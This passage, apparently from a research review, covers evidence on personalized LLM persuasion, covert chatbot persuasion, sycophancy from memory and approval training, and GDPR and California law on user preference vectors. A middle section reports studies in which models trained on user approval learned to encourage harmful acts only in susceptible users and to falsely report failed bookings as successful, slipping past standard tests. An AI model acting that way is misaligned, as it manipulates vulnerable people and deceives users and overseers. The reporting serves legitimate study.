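The best-known experiment is in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 900 participants debated a subject such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

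Compared with a human opponent who lacked the personal facts, GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. This figure combines the effect of having the facts with the effect of replacing a human opponent with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. The 81.2% figure is often mistaken for the effect of personalization alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

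Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personalization. The article originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds of higher agreement (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). For someone with an even chance of ending up above a given level of agreement, that increase would raise the chance to 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment can't distinguish a large benefit from none.

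The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to measure a small effect of personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their opinions on a 100-point scale. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They included the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with such information plus demographic and political details, or gave the same personal data to the reward model that picked the replies. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point.

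Other changes mattered much more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the 8.3-point effect of telling it only to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Moral reframing, in which the model ties its argument to the listener's core values, did worse than the plain instruction. This counts against value-based arguments being especially powerful, but the models had to guess each participant's values from the conversation or from details such as political party. A profile like those of Poole and Jahanbakhsh might have made the technique work better.

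The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. Either way, a chatbot can mislead many people without any information about them.

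### Why the results differ

Earlier studies of single messages also had conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested 1,788 people and found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend an experiment in which political messages matched to demographic traits were no more persuasive than unmatched ones, though they expect that matching will show some advantage with better models and methods.

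Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The studies by Matz and colleagues included ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and people can rate a message highly without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats these ratings and actual changes of mind as separate outcomes. It describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

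The personal data differed too. Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old woman with a degree doesn't help much in predicting which argument for a carbon tax she would accept, so a null result for demographic facts doesn't rule out an effect of a detailed value profile. Bad data can also make a message less effective. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals written for a different sort of person from the recipient did worst in both. A holder who relies on noisy user vectors would send many people the wrong appeal.

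Even a chatbot given no personal data can tailor its arguments to what a person says in the conversation. A participant who objects that a tax would hurt commuters, for example, has told the chatbot which concern to address. This may explain why personal data added so little in the 2025 experiments, where participants wrote several messages each. If so, a stored record would be more useful for an advert or a first message, before the person has said anything.

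None of these experiments used a reward function learned from a person's own choices to persuade that person. Hackenburg and colleagues' personalized reward model comes closest, but it used stated opinions and demographics. The wider literature adds little, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalization. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalization works best and how much it adds, because a persuader with personal data can always ignore it. That is true of an ideal persuader, but the donation experiments show that real persuaders can use personal data badly.

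### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the subject and pay people to discuss it. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users pick the subjects. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then secretly told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks later, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A comparison group's opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations after one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group and about 21 in the comparison group.

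The covert version had few openings to argue for basic income, which it brought up in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had chosen an issue with many natural openings and had added economic news to create more. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats had suggested more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

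Participants who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could change public opinion just by adding a secret instruction to its chatbot. It's weaker evidence about preference models, because Velez and colleagues didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about each person. They also used a restrained instruction and didn't train the chatbot specifically to persuade. A record could help a persuader find openings, but in this experiment having more openings didn't lead to more persuasion.

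### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence asked it for advice. In another, the booking system failed when the model tried to book a trip for the user.

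When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to encourage drug use and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of the users seeking advice would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

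Training favours giving harmful encouragement only to susceptible users because this can earn the highest average rating. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Good advice gets an average rating of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.3 from susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets 0.2 and 0.9. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and giving everyone encouragement averages 0.214. Giving ordinary users good advice and susceptible users encouragement averages 0.802. The model can do this only if it can tell the two groups apart, and a stored user model could help it do so. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse when each user has their own adapter, but they didn't test this.

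Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training.

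Language models played all of these users, and the researchers designed some to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond that way.

A milder case occurred in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases,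 though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

The episode supports Williams and colleagues' finding that training on approval can make a chatbot tell people what they want to hear. It provides no evidence for their other finding, that the chatbot can single out susceptible users, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o did this. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and that people rewarded both in the short term.

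### What a memory does to agreement

Jain and colleagues tested whether information about a user makes a chatbot more agreeable without further training. Over two weeks, 38 students at American colleges each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person had done anything wrong.

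| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

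The details don't support the idea that the models agreed more because they had learned what each student wanted to hear. The profile contained less information than the conversations it was based on, yet it raised agreement much more in three models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may have caused much of the increase. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of a student's personality did not come with more agreement.

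Models did mirror users' political views more closely when they had inferred those views accurately. The students read short explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own views. Giving the model a student's past conversations made no difference to the ratings on average. But where a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher than where it had inferred nothing. This is the clearest evidence that a record of someone's values changes what that person reads about politics, though Jain and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations changed anyone's views.

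All five models are now at least a year old, and the result for GPT-5.1 shows that a memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more agreeable.

### Manipulation with and without a plan

When a holder manipulates users on purpose, somebody has chosen a belief or an action as the goal. An investigator with access to the company could find traces of that choice, such as an instruction to the chatbot, a reward model trained on changes of opinion, or a contract with a campaign. When training produces manipulation that nobody asked for, the only stated goal may be user satisfaction, so the investigator would have to look for evidence in how the system treats different people.

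The distinction between accidental and deliberate manipulation can fade over time. If a company learns that its approval ratings reward harmful advice to a few users and keeps training on those ratings, it can no longer call the result accidental.

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for political shifts in its answers. This should work for an instruction that affects every user, but it could miss a system that behaves differently only with certain users, because an auditor's new account has no history. An auditor would have to load the system with realistic user records, including those of vulnerable people, and compare its answers with and without the records.

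### What a detailed record of values adds

The best estimate is that using personal data to word an argument adds less than half a point on a 100-point scale to what a skilled persuader achieves without that data. A richer record might add more, but nobody has measured that yet.

The record may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. In the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an exploratory analysis found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Suppose a conversation raises the signing rate by 30 percentage points among supporters and 5 points among others, and half the public are supporters. A hundred conversations with randomly chosen people would add 17.5 signatures. If a campaign used preference models to choose people, and 80% of them were supporters, a hundred of the same conversations would add 25. Asking supporters to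 sign a petition isn't manipulative, but someone could use the same sorting to find people who are lonely, frightened or in debt, and a different message might work on them.

The evidence is thinnest for long relationships, in which a chatbot has months to build its record and gain the user's trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. One version had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalization didn't make people feel closer, nor did it lead them to accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a final test.

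Two exploratory results were weak evidence in the other direction. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster from day to day. Both effects were small, and the analyses didn't correct for the number of comparisons. If the second effect is real, memory leads people to disclose more, which gives the system more to remember. Akbulut and colleagues followed people for only five days, and their chatbot wasn't meant to change anyone's mind.

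Over a longer period, it also becomes hard to tell whether a system has adapted to a user or changed them. Suppose a chatbot gives a user slightly more nationalist explanations every month, and after two years the user picks nationalist answers 80% of the time instead of 50%. The user vector fits the new choices, so the model's predictions become more accurate, and the user may be more satisfied than before. The records would look the same if the user had changed for unrelated reasons and the chatbot had adapted. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to give some randomly chosen users unpersonalized answers for many months and measure everyone's values with questions asked outside the chatbot.

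## When data protection law covers a learned preference model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over records about them and imposes duties on the companies that hold those records. These rights and duties apply to a user model only if it is *personal data*. A user model may also be *special category data*, which includes data revealing political opinions or religious beliefs. A company may use such data only if the person explicitly consents or another exception from a short list applies. The EU's highest court does not appear to have ruled on a learned preference model, so lawyers have to judge whether one falls into either category from cases about exam scripts, bank shareholders, an official's partner and web browsing.

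### What makes a record personal

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person and somebody can tell which person. An account number or a device's online identifier can be enough to identify someone, even without a name.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the first condition broadly in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The accountants' institute refused, and Ireland's data protection commissioner sided with the institute. The CJEU disagreed and held that both a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. It explained that the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that their "content, purpose or effect" links them to a particular person.

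A user vector qualifies on all three grounds of content, purpose and effect, and one would be enough. It summarizes what one user chose, is meant to predict what that user will like, and causes the user to get different answers than other users get. Korff (2014) quotes an older test from European regulators that leads to the same result. Under it, data relate to a person if someone uses them to "determine or influence the way in which that person is treated or evaluated".

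The best precedent for a company arguing that a user vector is not personal data is YS and others, a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data*, the CJEU held that the legal analysis in an immigration service's internal document was not personal data. A company could say that a user vector is likewise its own analysis of the user's choices. But the Dutch document analysed how the law applied to an applicant, whereas a vector describes the user's tastes. The vector is closer to the examiner's comments in Nowak's 2017 case.

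A record of a user's preferences can be personal data even if it consists of numbers. The online advertising industry uses a code called the TC string to store which kinds of tracking a web user has accepted. In 2024 the CJEU held that this string is personal data when someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. The TC string is the closest thing to a user vector that the court has ruled on, because both store one person's preferences in a form that few people can read.

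### The same data in different hands

The second condition is that the person is identifiable, which can depend on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors after the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the commenters' names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

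The CJEU made three points in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that matter for preference models. The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected and passed to Deloitte in coded form. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. The court also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, since that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The comments remained personal data for the SRB because it still had the key. Finally, whether the SRB had to tell people about the transfer depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

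The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions. A company that plans to send coded user vectors to a contractor therefore has to tell its users, even if the contractor could never identify them.

In a 2016 case about IP addresses, the CJEU held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

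### Do shared weights contain anybody's data?

The shared function φ is a harder case than a user vector, and regulators have disagreed about models of this kind. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that a language model stores no personal data.

The paper mainly argues that a model's weights lack the "direct, targeted association" with a person that an exam script, an IP address or a TC string has. Before training, software splits text into fragments, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another in the training text as a whole. The paper also argues that attacks which extract training text do not change this conclusion. Such attacks take expertise and access to the original training data, and they may be illegal,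 so they could fall outside the means that the court considers reasonable. If the Commissioner is right, people can't demand that a company delete information about them from a model's weights, and another company may use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued that if attacks on a model can recover information about people in its training data, the law might classify the model itself as personal data, and those people could then have rights over it. They drew on model inversion, which recovers facts about people in the training data, and membership inference, which tests whether a person's data was used in training. *Governing machine learning models* disputes their argument on technical and legal grounds, and objects to what it sees as a trend in the courts to make the definition of personal data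 cover "everything data-related".

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model and an insignificant risk that queries could produce it, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to be more resistant to attempts to extract data than one available only to a company's employees.

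The opinion is guidance for regulators and does not bind the courts, but it is more convincing than the Hamburg paper on this point. Splitting a name into fragments doesn't stop a model from reassembling them. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), acknowledges that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The Hamburg Commissioner's argument about effort is stronger, but it depends on the state of the technology, because an attack that only specialists could carry out in 2024 may be routine a few years later.

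The EDPB's test is also stricter than the usual measures of attack success. Suppose a membership attack detects two of 10,000 contributors with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.5001, almost the same as random guessing, yet the model would not be anonymous, because the risk to those two people is far from insignificant. To show that its model is anonymous, a company would need evidence about its most exposed users, such as people with unusual tastes, or a strong differential privacy guarantee that covers everything each person contributed.

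None of this supports treating individual user vectors as anonymous. The Hamburg Commissioner contrasts language models with the TC string because the string's function is to represent one user's preferences. A user vector has the same function. The EDPB says that a model designed to provide data about particular people in its training set can't be anonymous, and gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. An adapter trained to reproduce one user's tastes is very similar.

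### Data that reveal a trait indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include temperament or moral values as such, although some moral values may count as philosophical beliefs. A record that a user dislikes blunt advice is therefore ordinary personal data unless it reveals something on the list.

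A user vector contains no field for politics or religion, so the main issue is whether Article 9 covers inferred traits. The CJEU addressed this in August 2022 in OT (C-184/20). Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission would publish the declaration online. The court held that the partner's name was special category data because readers could usually deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

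In Meta Platforms (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the CJEU applied the same approach to behaviour. Germany's competition authority had challenged Meta's practice of collecting data about people's visits to other websites and apps and linking that data to their Facebook accounts. Visiting a gay dating site or a political party's website may reveal information that Article 9 protects. The court held that the article's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it.

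The EDPB recalls that, under the same judgment, a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the prohibition if the company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point. A developer may be able to separate a log of choices by filtering out comparisons about abortion before storing them. But each number in a finished vector can depend on every choice the user made, so the developer can't remove the influence of the abortion questions without refitting the vector from the remaining choices.

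### How much does a vector have to reveal?

On a broad reading of these judgments, Article 9 covers almost every preference vector, because with enough users a classifier could probably use even a taste for formal prose to predict someone's religion or party slightly better than the base rate. A good reason for this reading is that a rule that applied only after someone had drawn the inference would often come too late. Facebook likes that seemed harmless predicted sexual orientation, and a company that doesn't care about its users' politics today may be sold to one that does.

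The objection is that this leaves very little outside Article 9. Film ratings, shopping histories and postcodes also correlate with sensitive traits. If companies needed explicit consent for all of them, people would see consent requests everywhere, and might not pay closer attention when a company really did want to know about their health or religion.

A narrow reading avoids this by looking at what the company does with the data. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users partly take this approach. Under them, a record that someone once visited a place of worship is not generally special category data by itself, but it can be if a company combines it with other data or uses it to sort people by belief. On this reading, a vector that only makes answers more concise is ordinary data, but it becomes special category data when somebody trains a classifier to predict the user's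 political party from it.

The version of this argument that depends on the company's purpose is hard to reconcile with Meta Platforms, where the CJEU said that the company's aim is irrelevant. But the CJEU left the German court to determine whether the data actually allowed sensitive information to be revealed, so it did not hold that every correlation is enough. In October 2024, in a case about an online pharmacy (Lindenapotheke, C-21/23), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though a customer may be buying for somebody else. A certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer was enough.

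The court has not said how certain an inference must be before data "reveal" a trait. A partner's name makes a person's sexual orientation almost certain. In the earlier example of a rare trait, a classifier's flag raised the probability that someone had the trait from 5% to 23%, and it is debatable whether that is enough.

The law is probably best read as treating a vector as special category data if it can be used to distinguish users by a protected trait clearly better than the base rate. This would cover a vector fitted to many choices between opposing political answers, but not one fitted only to questions about spreadsheets. Most real vectors would fall in between. Without a published test on such vectors, a company can't assume that its own fall outside the category.

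### When the inference is wrong

Information about a person does not have to be true or proven to count as personal data, according to PANELFIT's legal guidelines *Personal data*. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if only accurate information counted. The EDPB expects AI models in particular to yield inaccurate personal data, because they infer it statistically.

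The answer is the same for special category data under Meta Platforms, and an Austrian case illustrates this for an inferred opinion. The Austrian postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic information, so that parties could target their advertising. One man was offended to learn that it had assigned him a high affinity for a party he did not support. The service had never asked about his politics, and the estimate was a statistical guess about people like him. The Austrian courts nevertheless treated it as data about his political opinions. When the CJEU ruled in 2023, the dispute was about whether he could get compensation for his distress.

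Once a company labels a named user "conservative", it has recorded a political opinion even if the label is wrong, and the error only makes the record worse for that user. An unlabelled vector can fall under Article 9 only because of what people can infer from it, so the accuracy of those inferences helps determine whether it is covered. If a classifier trained on such vectors predicts users' politics no better than the base rate, the vectors reveal little. The company would still create special category data if it stored the classifier's guesses in users' files.

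### Five records

The table applies both tests to five records that a personalized chatbot might produce.

| Record | Is it personal data? | Is it special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| A vector tied to an account | Yes | Yes, if it clearly separates users by a protected trait; disputed if the link is weak |
| The same vector with the name removed | Yes for a holder that can link it back to the person; possibly not for others | As above, for any holder for whom it is personal data |
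| Pooled weights | Yes, unless the risk of extracting data is insignificant for every contributor | Possible if someone can extract sensitive data |
| A vector kept only on the user's phone | Yes, but the GDPR may not apply to anyone's use of it | As for the account vector, if the GDPR applies |
| A text profile saying that the person values tradition | Yes, if it is linked to the person | Uncertain; depends on context |

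Removing the name from a user's preference vector protects their identity less than it seems to, because the numbers alone can single them out. Suppose a company has a million users and stores a vector of eight numbers for each user, with each number rounded to one of ten levels. That allows 100 million possible vectors. If users were spread evenly over them, only about 1% would share a vector with anyone else. Real users cluster, so more would share one, but companies normally store the numbers far more precisely, which makes shared vectors rarer.

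A unique vector does not by itself identify its user, but PReF's fitting problem has a single best solution, so anyone who has φ and a user's recorded choices can recompute that user's vector and look for it in the file. A company that deletes the names but keeps each account's choices can therefore still identify everyone. A buyer who gets only the file may not be able to identify anyone, in which case the data might not be personal for that buyer under EDPS v SRB. If the buyer also has φ and chats from some of the same people, it could identify those people, and their vectors would then be personal data for the buyer too.

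Even if the finished pooled weights are anonymous, the company used people's choices to train them. If those choices revealed political opinions, the training itself needed an exception from the prohibition in Article 9.

Keeping the vector on the phone may mean that no company is responsible for it, even though it contains the same information about the user. The GDPR does not apply to what people do with data for purely personal or household purposes, so users have no obligations when they look at their own vectors. That exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for processing the data. The CJEU held in 2018 that an organization can share responsibility for processing even if it has no access to the data. A company that decides which choices the phone records and what the vector is for could therefore be responsible for the vector without ever seeing it. A company that only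 sells software the user controls has a better case that the law doesn't apply to it. Even if the vector stays on the phone, a company can fit its own copy if the app reports which of several answers the vector ranked highest.

Whether the text profile's mention of tradition reveals a user's religion depends on context. In Schwartz's scheme of values, tradition includes maintaining family, cultural and religious customs, so the phrase could describe a devout Catholic or an atheist who likes Christmas dinners. Suppose 40% of users are religious, and the profile mentions tradition for 60% of them and for 25% of everyone else. A mention then raises the probability that a user is religious from 40% to about 62%. This is weaker evidence than a partner's name gives about sexual orientation, and a court could rule either way. If the profile also records that the user fasts during Ramadan, it clearly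 reveals the user's religion.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organizations.

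Supporters saw this as writing the court's rule into the statute. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames the regulators' "maximalist readings" for making reform necessary. The regulators disagreed, writing in a joint opinion that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what the law covers. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the data protection regulator for the EU's institutions, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

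The first half of the proposed definition is close to EDPS v SRB, but the rule about later recipients goes further. In that judgment and an earlier one about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU accepted that data can become personal when a company makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned. Under the Commission's text, a data broker that could not identify the people behind a file of vectors without names might treat the file as outside the GDPR, even while selling it to a company that could identify them.

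On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position that rejects the new definition and keeps the existing one. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the position instead adds rules on pseudonymization (replacing names with codes), with technical and legal guidance from the EDPB. Rudl expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament, so the Commission's wording could still return in some form, but as of December 2026 the existing definition remains the law.

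The proposals would change Article 9 too. A draft leaked shortly before the proposal would have limited much of Article 9's protection to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have reversed OT for most purposes. The Commission dropped that idea and instead proposed an exception for developing and operating AI systems. Companies using the exception would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. That requirement suits stray medical details in training text better than a model meant to learn a user's opinions. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected to writing an exception for a single technology into the law. But according to White, the governments' agreed position still allows the use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards.

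The governments also want to make it easier for companies to use personal data for AI without consent by claiming a legitimate interest. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation". If the change became law, a user vector would still be personal data, but the user would have less control over whether a company could build one.

### California

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, expressly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. A user vector fits this description almost exactly. In 2022 the state's attorney general gave the opinion that the definition covers inferences a business generates internally, even when it draws them from public information that would not itself count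 as personal information.

Under AB 1008, a 2024 law, the definition of personal information has stated since January 2025 that such information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This is much closer to the EDPB's view than to the Hamburg Commissioner's. The definition clearly covers an adapter that would describe its user's opinions if prompted. Whether it covers φ alone is less clear, because φ outputs features of a text, which reveal nothing about a person until someone combines them with that person's vector.

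California protects political opinions less than the EU does. Its list of sensitive personal information includes information that reveals religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership or ethnic origin, but not political opinions. A record that someone probably votes Republican is therefore ordinary personal information, unless it also reveals something on the list.

The company's purpose matters in California as well. People can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, unless the business collects and uses it for purposes other than inferring characteristics about them. A chatbot company might avoid this limit by saying that it stores a user's questions about prayer only to answer them. That argument is harder to make once the company fits a user vector to the same conversations, because the vector's purpose is to infer what the user is like. In the EU, the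 Court of Justice ruled out this kind of defence in *Meta Platforms*.

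## Rights, limits and design choices that could protect users

If a user model counts as personal data, the GDPR restricts what its holder may do with it, even if the user never complains. These restrictions work best against hidden uses of the model, such as advertising or credit scoring. They do little to limit what outsiders can learn from an assistant's choices. They are also easier to apply to a text profile than to a list of numbers.

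### Limits on the holder

A company needs a legal ground for fitting a user model. For a chatbot, the realistic ones are the user's consent, a contract the company can't fulfil without the model, and the company's legitimate interests, weighed against the user's. The contract ground is weak because a chatbot can answer questions without a user vector. In Meta Platforms, the CJEU doubted that a social network had to personalize content in order to provide its service. If the vector is also special category data, the company will usually need explicit consent.

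Consent protects people only as far as they understand what they are agreeing to. A user who lets a company use their clicks to provide "better answers" may not realize that those clicks could also reveal their religion. The company may not know this either, unless it has tried to predict religion from its users' preference vectors.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely the two purposes are connected, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Suppose the company behind Tom's assistant told him it would learn from his choices to improve its answers, and others now want to use the resulting vector.

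Using the vector to choose adverts would serve the company's advertisers, and Tom had no reason to expect that. The company would almost certainly need his consent. Even if it relied on another legal ground, he could stop this use at any time by objecting, because the right to object to direct marketing has no exceptions.

The obstacles to using the vector for credit are greater. If the company turned the vector into a reliability score and lenders relied heavily on it, the company would itself be making an automated decision about Tom. EU consumer credit rules that took effect on 20 November 2026 also require lenders to judge borrowers by their income, spending and other finances, and bar special category data from that assessment.

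Purpose limitation protects users least against the police. A law can require the company to hand over Tom's data, whatever the company promised him, if that law is necessary and proportionate. Separate EU rules govern how the police then handle the data. The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it would not stop the police from using Tom's vector alongside other evidence.

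The principle also fails when a company describes its purposes vaguely. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, observe that broad wording in terms and conditions has made it ineffective in the past. A company can support its promise by letting only the service that picks answers use φ. An advertising department that copied the vectors would struggle to interpret them without φ.

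Companies must also limit how much data they keep and for how long. In October 2024, in a case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the CJEU held that a company may not use everything it has collected about a person for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. This principle could limit the length of a user's vector. On simulated PRISM users, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six functions, so a company that stores 100 numbers per user should have to show what the other 94 add. A time limit has to cover the vector as well as the chats.

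A company has to assess the risks in writing before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. This assessment would be a natural place to run the missing test of whether a classifier can predict religion or political party from user vectors. But the company assesses itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

### What a company could usefully say about 16 numbers

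Suppose Tom asks the company for his data and receives 16 unlabelled numbers. These numbers alone would not satisfy the GDPR, which entitles him to a copy of his personal data in a form he can understand.

The best guide to what a user should get is the 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her contradicted the refusal, because it indicated very good credit.

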